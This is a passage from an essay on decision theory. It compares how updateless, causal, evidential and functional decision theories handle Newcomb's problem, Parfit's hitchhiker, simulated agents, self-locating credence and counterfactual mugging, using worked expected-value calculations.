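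Dai isn't satisfied, because the date of the change then matters a great deal and can look like an accident. A man who decides to be updateless might think that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the idea. Dai asks why he shouldn't now act as if he had. DiGiovanni answers that failing to do so would be a mistake only from the standpoint of a hypothetical younger self, and the man isn't deciding from that standpoint. To show that the man is mistaken from his own standpoint, Dai would have to show that he hasn't really received the evidence on which he updated. That would be very hard to argue in the case of Alice, who is holding a green marble.

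## Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker who may be a simulation

An agent who updates on everything she sees could still carry out her plan if she learns less from what she sees than she thought. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) takes both boxes because she is sure that the predictor has already filled the opaque one or left it empty. At the ATM, she refuses to pay because she is sure that the motorist has already driven her to town. If the prediction came from a simulation of her, she could not be sure of either, because she might be the simulation.

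Aaronson (2005) proposed this idea in the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. Neal (2006) had reached it independently, and reports in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that the journal *Mind* had rejected a paper he wrote on the subject twenty years earlier.

Neal starts by asking how the predictor can be so accurate. People predict one another every day, but the choice between one box and two is harder to predict because it could depend on any of the agent's memories, such as a remark her grandmother once made about greed. Neal concludes that the predictor would have to measure the relevant parts of her brain beforehand and then simulate her thinking on a very powerful computer. On a functionalist view of the mind, according to which anything that works in the right way is conscious, this simulation is a conscious being. It seems to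 her, too, that she is standing in front of two boxes, so the agent can't tell from her experience whether she is the original person or the simulation.

If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, so one-boxing gains the original $1,000,000. If she is the original, one-boxing costs her $1,000. Cooper and colleagues give the result for an agent who thinks the two equally likely. One-boxing is ahead by

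½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

She therefore one-boxes without giving up CDT. One-boxing is better as long as her credence that she is the simulation exceeds 1/1,001. FQxI's *Outside the Box*, a popular article from a physics research organisation, concludes that she should always assume she is the simulation, which is more than she needs to believe.

Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would certainly advise the chooser to take both. Neal replies that if she is the simulation, the friend may not exist, and that a friend who does exist and understands the situation would tell her to take one box. This second claim holds only if the friend is also unsure whether he is in the simulation. If he knew he was looking at a real box with real money in it, he would tell her to take both.

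The simulation argument and functional decision theory both lead to one-boxing, but for different reasons. In Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, the agent reasons as if one output of her decision procedure determined both the prediction and the act. In the simulation argument, as Cooper and colleagues point out, she controls either the prediction or the act, and doesn't know which.

### A predictor who is right three times in four

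Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. Ex ante, one-boxing is then worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. The predictor could reach this accuracy by tossing a fair coin and simulating the agent only if it lands tails. After tails, he fills the opaque box only if the simulation one-boxes. After heads, he fills it with probability 1/2.

When the agent sees the boxes, she is in the same position as Sleeping Beauty. She chooses once after heads and twice after tails, and can't tell the three occasions apart. A halfer keeps credence 1/2 in tails and splits it equally between the simulation and the original, so her credence that she is the simulation is 1/4. A thirder gives each of the three occasions credence 1/3.

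Both one-box when $1,000,000 is at stake, but they choose differently with the smaller prize in the last column of the table. The ex ante row gives the difference between the two policies, and the other rows give the difference that a follower of CDT calculates when she sees the boxes.

| | Credence that she is the simulation | One-boxing ahead by, prize $1,000,000 | One-boxing ahead by, prize $2,500 |
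|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | | $499,000 | $250 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | $332,667 | $167 |
| Halfer | 1/4 | $249,250 | −$125 |

The thirder's figures are two thirds of the ex ante ones because she calculates the effect of one choice and expects to make 1.5 choices. Her figure therefore always has the same sign as the plan's, so she one-boxes whenever the plan favours it, which is for any prize above $2,000. A halfer who follows CDT one-boxes only if the prize is above $3,000.

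Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) gives a general setting for such cases. The world moves through a series of states, and in each the agent acts only on her present observation. A simulated choice and a real one can occur in two states where she observes the same thing. Taylor shows that a thirder using CDT could stably follow every updateless policy in this setting, but that some policies she could stably follow are not updateless, as with the absent-minded driver.

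The result holds even when the agent is very unlikely to be the simulation. Suppose the predictor simulates her once and then relies on the answer for 1,000 identical copies, who want to maximize their total winnings. A thirder's credence that she is the simulation is only 1/1,001, but the simulation's choice determines what is in 1,000 boxes. One-boxing is ahead by

1/1,001 × 1,000 × $1,000,000 − 1,000/1,001 × $1,000 ≈ $998,000.

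### The hitchhiker at a simulated ATM

The argument can be adapted to the hitchhiker, though none of these authors gives the arithmetic below. Suppose the motorist studies the hitchhiker in the desert, simulates her standing at the ATM, and takes her to town only if the simulation pays. The simulation seems to remember the desert and the ride. Suppose also that the simulation cares about the original's life and money as if they were its own. As before, rescue is worth $1,000,000 and the payment is $1,000.

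A hitchhiker who expects to pay believes that both a simulation and an original stand at the ATM at some point, so she gives credence 1/2 to being each. If she is the simulation, paying causes the motorist to rescue the original, who then pays as well and is left with $999,000. If she is the original, paying costs her $1,000. Paying is therefore ahead by

0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000.

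The motorist never drives a refuser to town, so a hitchhiker who expects to refuse but finds herself at the ATM must conclude that she is the simulation. Paying would then save the original's life, which gives her an overwhelming reason to pay, so refusing is not ratifiable. For a hitchhiker who expects to pay, paying is the better act if her credence that she is the simulation is above 1/1,000.

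The hitchhiker's problem now has the same structure as the absent-minded driver's. The simulated ATM is her first exit and the real one is her second, which she reaches only if she "continues" at the first by paying. Dying in the desert corresponds to the disastrous area, paying in the simulation but refusing in town corresponds to home, and paying both times corresponds to the motel. If she pays with probability p, her credence that she is the simulation is 1/(1 + p), the same as the driver's credence that he is at the first exit. But paying both times is worth $999,000, only $1,000 less than refusing in town, so her best plan is to pay every time, whereas the driver's was to continue with probability 2/3.

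The simulation also makes the case of a motorist who never errs coherent. Leong had to ask what a refuser's procedure would return for an input it never receives, but here the simulated refuser does receive that input.

A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) also pays. If she might be the simulation, she can no longer conclude from seeing the town that the motorist has rescued anyone, and her paying is good evidence that he will.

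Neal allows for a predictor who makes mistakes, as long as they don't come from the simulation itself. For example, a careless assistant might misreport the result of an accurate simulation. If the motorist gets the wrong result this way 1% of the time, a few refusers reach town, but someone who expects to refuse should still be 99% confident that she is the simulation. Paying is still better by about $970,000. Errors within the simulation would weaken the argument more. If the simulation went wrong whenever a person thought of some particular reason for refusing, a hitchhiker who had just thought of that reason could infer that her choice and the simulation's may differ.

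### Whether the simulation would care

Neal notes that the argument assumes some sympathy between the simulation and the original, or else that the agent intended all along to give the money to a good cause. Aaronson returned to the subject in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, where one commenter asked what the simulated chooser will find when she opens the box, and another asked why the predictor wouldn't end the simulation once he has his answer.

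This is awkward for the hitchhiker, whom Yudkowsky describes as perfectly selfish. If she is the simulation and cares only about what happens to herself, she gains nothing by getting the original out of the desert. A little sympathy would be enough to make her pay. If she values the original's fate at a fraction w of her own, and thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, she pays whenever w exceeds 1/999, but w is 0 for a perfectly selfish agent.

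A defender can answer that stipulating that the simulation is selfish doesn't settle whether she pays, because it isn't obvious what selfishness requires here. She remembers being stranded, wanted the stranded woman to live, and thinks of that woman as herself. She pays if she cares about that woman, but not if she cares only about whoever is having these experiences now. Armstrong had a similar difficulty with selfish copies in green rooms, and doubted that selfishness is a stable concept. The paperclip maximizer from the green rooms wouldn't have this difficulty, because it doesn't matter to her whose choice produces the paperclips.

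### A motorist who only reads faces

Parfit's stranger and Yudkowsky's motorist make their predictions by looking at the traveller's face, not by simulating anybody. One of the first comments on Aaronson's original post made the same objection about Newcomb's problem, that the solution works only if predicting someone requires a complete emulation of her. Neal replies that anyone who presents the problem as a serious paradox should at least hint at how else the predictor could be so accurate, given that Nozick ruled out causes that work backwards in time.

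That is a fair demand when the predictor is almost never wrong. But the plan and the act still conflict when the predictor is much less accurate, since paying and one-boxing are the better plans even if the predictions are only slightly better than chance. A good judge of character could predict that well without creating a second conscious being. The coin-tossing example shows that a predictor could be right 75% of the time by simulating people, but an experienced psychologist might do as well by interviewing them.

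But the hitchhiker doesn't have to be convinced that the motorist simulates people. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, offers a way to turn such a suspicion into a credence, though his own question is whether all of us live in a computer simulation. He starts from the premise that if someone knew only that there were r simulated people like her for every unsimulated one, her odds of being simulated should be r to 1. He then proves that if she is unsure of the ratio, her odds should be at least as high as the ratio she would expect on the supposition that she is *not* simulated.

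In his example, a person supposes that she is not simulated and, given that, assigns probability 0.9 to there being no simulated people and 0.1 to there being 100 for each unsimulated person. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is therefore 10. She is nine times as likely to be unsimulated in a world without simulations as to be unsimulated in a world with them, and in a world with them she is 100 times as likely to be simulated as not. The three possibilities therefore have weights 9, 1 and 100, so the odds that she is simulated are 100 to 10.

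Under this rule, even a small chance that the motorist simulated her is enough for the hitchhiker at the ATM to pay. Suppose she thinks that if she is really in town, there is a 1% chance that the motorist simulated her once. Her odds of being the simulation should then be at least 1 to 100, about ten times what she needs in order to pay. This assumes that the real and simulated hitchhikers have the same evidence because they have the same experiences. Someone who thinks that seeing a real ATM provides evidence that seeing a simulated one cannot would reject the calculation.

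Even if the argument that the hitchhiker may be a simulation is right, it wrongly makes her payment depend on how the motorist predicts her behaviour. Two motorists might be equally accurate, one because he simulates travellers and the other because he has been picking them up for forty years. Her plan in the desert would be the same for both. At the ATM, she would pay the first but not the second, if she were certain that he did not simulate her.

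Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent could identify with the prediction even if nobody is simulated. Perhaps whether she should think she might *be* something depends only on how it behaves, so that if it will certainly act as she does, she should treat it as an exact copy. They have a practical reason for using such a broad criterion. Twins in a prisoner's dilemma might wear shoes of different colours. If each is certain which twin she is because she can see her shoes, CDT no longer matches the plan, although the shoes don't affect how either twin decides. But even if the hitchhiker should wonder whether she is a conscious simulation, it is less clear that she should wonder whether she is a motorist's impression of her face.

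### Twins who are only partly alike

Most predictors and lookalikes don't behave exactly as the agent does. Cooper and colleagues call the parts of the world that depend on her policy, causally or not, *dependants*. A *dependence function* gives each dependant's action probabilities for every policy she might have. If she one-boxes with probability p, an exact copy one-boxes with probability p, and the 75%-accurate predictor fills the box with probability 0.25 + 0.5p.

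The main example concerns identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, whom the police have caught robbing a bank. Each can cooperate with her sister by staying silent or defect by testifying against her. The police give Theodora a drug that stops her from forming memories and wake her twice, and she faces the decision each time. Testifying on either occasion incriminates Dorothea. Dorothea cares only about her own sentence, and her utilities are as follows.

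| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Defecting gains Dorothea 2 whatever her sister does, so ordinary CDT favours it. But the twins think alike. In one version, Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

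This means Theodora is the more indecisive twin. She cooperates with probability only 5/6 when Dorothea is certain to cooperate, and still cooperates with probability 1/6 when Dorothea is certain to defect.

To use the simulation argument, Cooper and colleagues find a way for simulations to produce this function. At each waking, Theodora could run three simulations of Dorothea, then do what the majority do with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. With two wakings there are six simulations and one real Dorothea, so a thirder in Dorothea's place gives credence 6/7 to being a simulation.

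If she is one, her choice matters only when the other two simulations at that waking disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then changes Theodora's chance of cooperating by 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, which has probability F(p), and in that case it is worth 3. If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2. The overall advantage of cooperating is

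6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2.

It is zero when p is about 0.36 or about 0.88, so Dorothea has no reason to depart from either policy. Always defecting is also ratifiable, because if all the simulations defect, no single one can change the majority. The best plan ex ante is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is worth about 2.19, compared with 2.08 for always defecting. Cooperating with probability 0.36 is worth about 1.68, the lowest value of any policy. So a CDT agent using this method can endorse the worst policy as well as the best.

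### Dependence that no simulation could produce

Cooper and colleagues prove that a finite number of simulations can reproduce a dependence function if and only if it can be written as a polynomial, with no negative coefficients, in the probabilities of the agent's acts. A predictor who is certain to fill a box if the agent randomises evenly, and certain not to if she always does the same thing, therefore can't be relying on simulations. However many he runs, an even randomiser will sometimes do the same thing in all of them, and he will mistake her for someone who doesn't randomise.

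A second version of the twins' case shows what to do then. Dorothea has taken medication that, with probability 0.2, confuses her and makes her choose at random. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, she now cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She thinks Theodora will cooperate at *both* wakings with that same probability, so Theodora's chance of cooperating at each waking is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. Dorothea's ex ante value is 2 + (0.8p + 0.1), so her best plan is to cooperate for certain. A square root is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce Theodora's chance at each waking.

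One remedy is to approximate Theodora by someone who runs many simulations and acts on the proportion that cooperate. As the number of simulations grows, the best policies for the approximate problem approach the best policies for the real one. Another remedy is to find simulations that match Theodora's behaviour only for policies very close to the one Dorothea expects to follow. This is enough for CDT, because an agent testing a policy compares it only with small departures from it.

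Cooper and colleagues' most general method, *generalised generalised thirding*, does without simulations. When the agent shifts her policy slightly towards some act, each dependant's behaviour shifts too. A *transformation function* gives the behaviour it shifts towards, and a *weight* gives the speed of the shift relative to her own. Her credence that she is at a particular decision point is proportional to the weight of the dependant who acts there, multiplied by the expected number of times that point occurs. For an exact copy the weight can be 1, which gives ordinary thirding.

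In the case with the medication, Cooper and colleagues give Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and Theodora a weight of 2. Theodora acts twice, so Dorothea's credence that she is really Dorothea is 0.8/(0.8 + 4) = 1/6. Cooperating costs her 2 if she is. If she is at one of Theodora's decisions, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. The overall advantage is

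5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6,

so she cooperates, as she planned.

Their central theorem extends Piccione and Rubinstein's result for exact copies to all differentiable dependence functions (roughly, those with no jumps or sharp corners). With these beliefs, the policy that is best ex ante is always ratifiable under CDT.

### Poisoned wine

The theorem fails if a dependant's behaviour can change discontinuously. Cooper and colleagues imagine someone with a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned it if he foresaw *any* positive probability that she would drink it. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, so her best policy is never to drink.

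Suppose she expects to follow that policy. Then the wine is safe, and if she is the real agent, drinking it gains her 1. If she is somehow the prediction, her act affects whether the bottle is poisoned, but she expects the real agent not to drink, so the poison makes no difference to her. As long as she gives any credence to being the real agent, she wants to drink.

No change to her beliefs will help as long as they meet two modest conditions. First, she gives some credence to being an exact copy of herself that has a chance of existing, and believes that if she is that copy, choosing an act makes the copy more likely to perform it. Second, she gives no credence to situations that have no chance of arising, such as holding a bottle of poisoned wine when she never drinks.

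The trouble arises because the predictor is sensitive to arbitrarily small probabilities. If he instead simulated her once and poisoned the wine only if the simulation drank, the chance of poisoning would vary smoothly with her probability of drinking. Her best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202. If she followed CDT and thought she was equally likely to be the simulation or the original, she would have no reason to depart from that policy.

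The method also requires the simulation and the original to randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show this with a predictor who puts $3 in whichever of two boxes the agent's simulation does not take, or in a random box if the simulation takes neither. Taking a box costs $1. If the simulation and the original can toss separate coins, the best policy is to choose a box at random, which is worth $0.50 on average, and it is the only ratifiable policy. If their coins always land the same way, any box the original takes will be empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But this policy is not ratifiable, because an agent who expects to take neither box believes that each has an even chance of containing $3, and so she wants to pay $1 for one of them.

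### Beliefs that seem chosen to fit the act

Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies, so a sceptic might suspect that all these credences were chosen to fit the plan. But they rule out the crudest form of wishful thinking by not letting the beliefs depend on the payoffs, so Dorothea can't become more confident that she is a simulation just because it would be convenient.

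The suspicion seems unfair when the predictor actually runs simulations, because how many he runs is a fact about the world, and an agent who learns it has an ordinary reason to wonder whether she is one of them. If he runs ten and ignores nine, she should be more confident that she is a simulation than if he ran only one, but her chance of being the one he uses is only 1/11. One-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, by about $90,800.

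The suspicion has more force against generalised generalised thirding, because a problem that allows one set of weights allows infinitely many. In the medication case, Cooper and colleagues' weights give Dorothea a credence of 1/6 that she is really Dorothea. When they treat the same case with simulations that match only nearby policies, her credence is 1/3. Both figures lead her to cooperate, but it is hard to see how both could be her degree of belief about who she is, or what evidence would help her choose between them. They look more like steps in a calculation of how the plan's value changes, much as Bostrom's shares of responsibility reproduced the plan for the copies in green rooms. An updateless agent reaches the same policy without using either figure.

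### Whether she must divide her credence equally

The simulation argument begins with an agent who gives equal credence to being the simulation and being the original. In their draft paper *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examine whether she must do so. They call a person at a time in a possible world a *center*. According to *Center Indifference*, any two centers in the same world should have the same probability before any evidence is considered. A weaker principle, which they think Elga and Lewis had in mind, applies only to centers with the same evidence. It is still enough to give a hitchhiker who pays credence 1/2 that she is the simulation.

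They think Center Indifference invites scepticism. Suppose science supports a theory on which most people with one's evidence are Boltzmann brains or live in simulations. Someone who accepts the principle must either reject the theory or believe that she is massively deceived. And if engineers were close to being able to keep brains in vats and feed them false experiences, she could keep trusting her senses only if she were confident that the project would fail. Likewise, the hitchhiker can't believe both that the motorist has run many simulations of her and that the ATM in front of her is probably real.

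The alternative is *Center Bias*, which gives a deceived center less probability than an undeceived one in the same world. Dogramaci and colleagues measure the bias by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.1, a deceived center gets a tenth of the probability of an undeceived one. Their motivation is that the usual reasons for trusting one's own senses don't extend to other people's. For example, some philosophers say a person may assume she isn't deceived because she couldn't inquire into anything otherwise. This argument gives her no reason to think other people aren't deceived.

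A simulated hitchhiker is certainly deceived, since the town she seems to be in does not exist. With a discount factor of 0.1, someone who expects to pay would have credence 1/11 that she is the simulation, and she would still pay. She would refuse only if the factor were below 1/999. The bias does not help someone who expects to refuse and is certain that the motorist never errs, because no undeceived hitchhiker would then reach the ATM.

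Center Bias has its own difficulty with fair coins. Dogramaci and colleagues describe a world with one undeceived person in a green room on Monday, who dies that night. Someone then tosses a fair coin. After tails, another undeceived person comes into existence on Tuesday in a green room. After heads, the Tuesday person is in a white room under green light, and so is deceived. On the supposition that it is Monday, heads and tails should be equally likely, since the coin has not been tossed yet. The two Monday centers therefore get equal probability. The undeceived Tuesday center gets the same probability as each of them, and the deceived one gets less.

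With a discount factor of 0.1, the four weights are 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, and the probability of heads is 1.1/3.1, or about 0.35. With a factor of zero, the probability would be the thirder's 1/3. But Beauty's credence changes only when she wakes, whereas here the coin looks biased before anyone has any evidence. Dogramaci and colleagues think problems of this kind are in some ways more pressing for Center Bias than for thirders. They also don't claim to have refuted Center Indifference. Two of them gave three arguments in 2025 that it has absurd consequences. In the draft, Dogramaci and colleagues concede that critics found questionable assumptions in two of those arguments and that the third shows only the scepticism everyone expected.

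Bias can again make CDT depart from the plan. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time, and the agent gives equal weight to each of the two occasions on which she is real and a tenth of that weight to the one on which she is the simulation. She one-boxes only if the prize is above $20,000. The plan favours one-boxing for any prize above $2,000, so for prizes in between she takes both boxes when she had planned to take one.

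## Counterfactual mugging and whether an earlier plan binds a later self

Parfit's hitchhiker gets something for her money, because travellers who wouldn't pay mostly die in the desert, but the person who pays in counterfactual mugging gets nothing. Nesov (2009) introduced the puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging* with Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people reliably and never lies. Omega tells an agent that a fair coin it just tossed landed tails, so it is asking her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay after tails. She had never heard of the game before and will never meet Omega again.

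Ex ante, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But she already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying just loses her $100. According to the LessWrong page *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of CDT and of EDT both refuse Omega, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them beforehand.

The plan to pay does not require Omega to be infallible. If the coin is fair and Omega predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability q, paying is the better policy whenever q is above 0.505. If Omega is infallible, paying is the better policy whenever the probability of heads is above 1/101.

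The no-spillover assumption fails here as it did for the woman with the umbrella, whose aunt rewarded her on wet mornings for what she would have done on dry ones. But she could expect many mornings of both kinds, while Nesov's agent plays only once. A comment on Nesov's post quotes an earlier puzzle by Joshua Von Korff that is also repeated, in which a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god every day. Paying seems much less strange in a repeated game, because someone who always pays Omega would gain $4,950 a round on average.

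Paying Omega is harder to defend than paying the motorist. Travellers who meet the motorist usually live if they would pay and die if they would refuse. But when Omega asks for money, everyone who refuses ends up $100 richer than everyone who pays. People who would pay do better on average only if we also count those whose coin landed heads.

One defence of paying the motorist also fails to justify paying Omega. Nate Soares, commenting on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, denies that the hitchhiker gives up a sure gain by paying at the ATM. He argues that if the motorist predicted her accurately, she would never have reached town as a refuser, so she should imagine refusing as dying in the desert. But Omega asks for the $100 after tails whether or not the agent would pay. She can refuse without contradicting anything she has observed, and she keeps her money. To justify paying, she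 has to give weight to a world she knows is not the actual one.

One of Nesov's commenters offers a more familiar case. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, he asks for his $100, and the commenter asks whether Bob is mugging you. One person replies that you owe him the money. Others point out that you have a friendship to protect, and that Bob might have given you a winning ticket even if you were someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Neither the debt nor the friendship fully applies to Omega.

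### If Omega simulates her

The simulation argument from Newcomb's problem also applies here. Suppose that after heads, Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent as she hears that the coin landed tails and decides whether to pay. After tails, it asks the real agent and has no need to simulate her. An agent who is asked for $100 could then be either of these, and there is exactly one such occasion for each result of the coin, so she gives each a credence of 1/2. If she is the simulation, paying causes Omega to give the original $10,000. If she is the original, it costs her $100. Paying is therefore worth

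½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and a follower of CDT pays. A thirder's figure equals the ex ante one because she expects to face this decision exactly once. A halfer might also include in her reference class the original after heads, whom nobody asks for anything. Her credence that she is the simulation is then 1/3 and paying is worth about $3,267, so she pays too.

As with the hitchhiker, this argument assumes that the simulation is conscious and cares about the original's money. It also requires someone to tell the simulation that the coin landed tails when it actually landed heads. If the agent assumes that Omega never says anything false, she can infer that she is the original. A defender could answer that words spoken inside a simulation are not Omega's own assertions. But Nesov also stipulates that her choice will change nothing else, which would be false if she were a simulation.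 The argument therefore works only if we relax the conditions of his puzzle.

With several simulations, the argument can support a bad policy. Suppose Omega asks for $101 after tails. After heads, it runs two simulations and gives the original person $100 only if both pay. Always paying then has an expected loss of $0.50 before the coin toss. A thirder who expects to pay gives credence 2/3 to being a simulation. Assuming the other simulation also pays, she values paying at ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33. Always paying is therefore ratifiable under CDT, although always refusing would be better, much as the absent-minded driver could get stuck turning down the inn.

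### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's theory doesn't require the agent to doubt who she is. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov posted his puzzle in March 2009 and Dai published the first statement of updateless decision theory that August. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) describes an AI that has to choose what its program should return for a given input, which consists of everything the AI remembers and perceives. The AI treats the universe as a larger program that runs the AI's program in various places. It works out how the larger program would run for each output its own program might return, and picks the output whose results it prefers. It also takes into account that a predictor may use a different program that always gives the same answer as the AI's.

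Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code. With the sides of the coin as Nesov has them, the AI starts with $100. After tails, it loses the $100 if its program returns "pay" for the input "tails". After heads, it gains $10,000 if Omega predicts that the program would return "pay" for that input. The AI values the two final balances equally, so the two outputs are worth

pay: ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050,

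refuse: ½ × $100 + ½ × $100 = $100.

The AI pays. It uses the input "tails" to identify which of its outputs it is now choosing, but not to remove heads from the calculation.

An updateless agent still learns from experience. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is higher the more probability it gave to the colour drawn. Its best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Conditionalization would give the same figures. The umbrella example would lead us to expect this, because the AI's answer after one sequence of balls has no effect on its score after another.

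An agent who follows functional decision theory pays Omega for similar reasons, since she too uses what she observes only to identify which output she is choosing. An agent who follows Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory pays the motorist in Parfit's hitchhiker but refuses to pay Omega, because she first updates on the coin having landed tails, and paying would then not improve the world she is in.

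In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes the idea behind Yudkowsky and Soares's theory as judging a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. He thinks this gives the wrong answer when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Although most people who take one box leave with $1,000,000, he thinks it is rational to take both because doing so is sure to yield $1,000 more. The objection is stronger in counterfactual mugging, because someone who pays after tails doesn't even end up rich.

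### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Nesov notes that someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay. If the coin landed tails, she would pay the $100 to avoid the larger loss, whatever her decision theory. Someone who thinks refusing is rational can accept this and say that the agent's only misfortune was having no chance to bind herself.

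Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines this kind of defence. He attributes the *Binding Principle* to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. It holds that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. One of their examples is Satan's apple. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, offering infinitely many pieces in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. She gains by taking each piece, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she could stop after the first hundred pieces.

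Meacham rejects the Binding Principle. An Eve who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different decision problem. Her success there doesn't excuse a theory that leads the original Eve to disaster. He allows that it would be an excuse if no theory could do better without binding, but he constructs one that does. Under *cohesive decision theory*, an agent does what she would have bound herself to do. She considers strategies that specify an act for every decision problem, and values each one at

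Σ over w of ic(w, given the strategy) × iu(w),

where w is a way the world might be, ic is her initial credence and iu is her initial utility. She then performs the act that the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. "Given the strategy" can have an evidential or a causal reading.

She pays on either reading if her initial credence in heads was 1/2 and Omega predicts her choice only after she has come into existence. Unlike a resolute chooser, she doesn't need to have made a plan, which matters because Nesov's agent never had the chance to make one. Meacham admits that the theory has odd consequences. It implies that an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar should go there even if she expects to drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

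He also asks whether decision theories are *self-recommending*, meaning that someone who follows one would choose it over the alternatives. This helps clarify a dispute about whether refusing Omega is inconsistent. A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) points out that a sophisticated chooser is consistent, because she foresees that she will refuse and so never plans to pay. Dai replies that she would still change her decision theory before the toss if she could, to become someone who pays. Her theory is therefore not self-recommending, even though her plans and acts agree. The commenter accepts that this may be so but asks why needing to commit oneself should count as a fault, and Parfit would have said that it shouldn't.

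The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests treating the reason to pay, such as cooperation with one's past self, as separate from decision theory. This fits the hitchhiker well, since an hour ago she badly wanted to be someone who would pay. It fits Nesov's agent less well, because her past self had never heard of Omega, and she can at most cooperate with what that self would have wanted.

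Carlsmith suspects that little of substance remains in dispute once everyone agrees that it is good to be a payer and to commit oneself in advance. He thinks the remaining disagreement may be about whether to call the payment itself "rational". But the question seems to be about more than wording for an agent who has not committed herself, because she still has to decide whether to hand over $100.

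### The known loss

She also knows exactly what she will get from each option. Under William MacAskill's principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, an agent who is certain of the payoffs should choose the option with the highest one. Paying Omega violates this principle. Carlsmith finds the principle attractive but not decisive, and he warns people who take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem against relying on it. If they could see into the opaque box, the principle would require them to take both boxes, whatever was in it. So they already give up $1,000 that they would take if they knew more. This argument doesn't apply to people who take both boxes from the start.

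Meacham discusses another case, from Arntzenius, in which accepting apparent losses pays off. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. Whichever prediction she hears, betting on the Red Sox then looks $1 better than betting on the Yankees. A follower of EDT therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 over the series. If she had bound herself to bet on the Yankees, she could have expected to gain $7.

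Someone who keeps to the plan seems to give up a sure dollar at each game, yet she ends up $14 ahead. A follower of CDT can object that she gives up nothing, because her bet has no influence on who wins. On this view the example shows a fault in EDT, and a follower of CDT would bet on the Yankees without any plan. I think this objection doesn't carry over to paying Omega, because the $100 is a loss under both theories.

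Several of Nesov's commenters raised the stakes. In one version, Omega would have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, and now asks the agent to murder 15 people. Someone who pays in the original case because the policy had a high expected value seems committed to agreeing here too, if the benefit after heads is large enough. One reply is that an agent who believes she is in this situation is more likely to have gone mad than to be right. Another commenter answers this by imagining a world in which Omega is well known and has kept such promises for years. A defender of the plan could still refuse if her initial values rule out murder whatever the benefit, but not just because the coin landed tails.

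### Caring about the other outcome

On one reading of updateless decision theory, the dispute is about what the agent values. In Dai's calculation, the AI has seen that the coin landed tails but still gives half the weight to what happens after heads. Dai allows these weights to be part of the AI's preferences over how a whole set of programs runs. On this reading, an ordinary agent who sees tails becomes certain that the coin landed tails and stops caring about what would have happened after heads. An updateless agent becomes just as certain but still cares about what would have happened after heads.

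Refusing Omega would then resemble Ulysses's problem with the Sirens, because the earlier agent can foresee that her later self will want something different. A refuser can reject this description by saying that she only ever cared about what would actually happen, and that the 1/2 she gave to heads measured her ignorance. That seems closer to how most people think of a coin toss, but an agent with the preferences Dai describes makes no mistake about the coin when she pays.

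An agent who follows EDT may pay even after updating if the coin's other outcome also happens. If a quantum coin lands both ways in different branches of the universe, the $10,000 goes to a real person in the heads branch, and an agent who cares about that person as much as about herself will pay. Nesov rules this out in a postscript by stipulating that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches.

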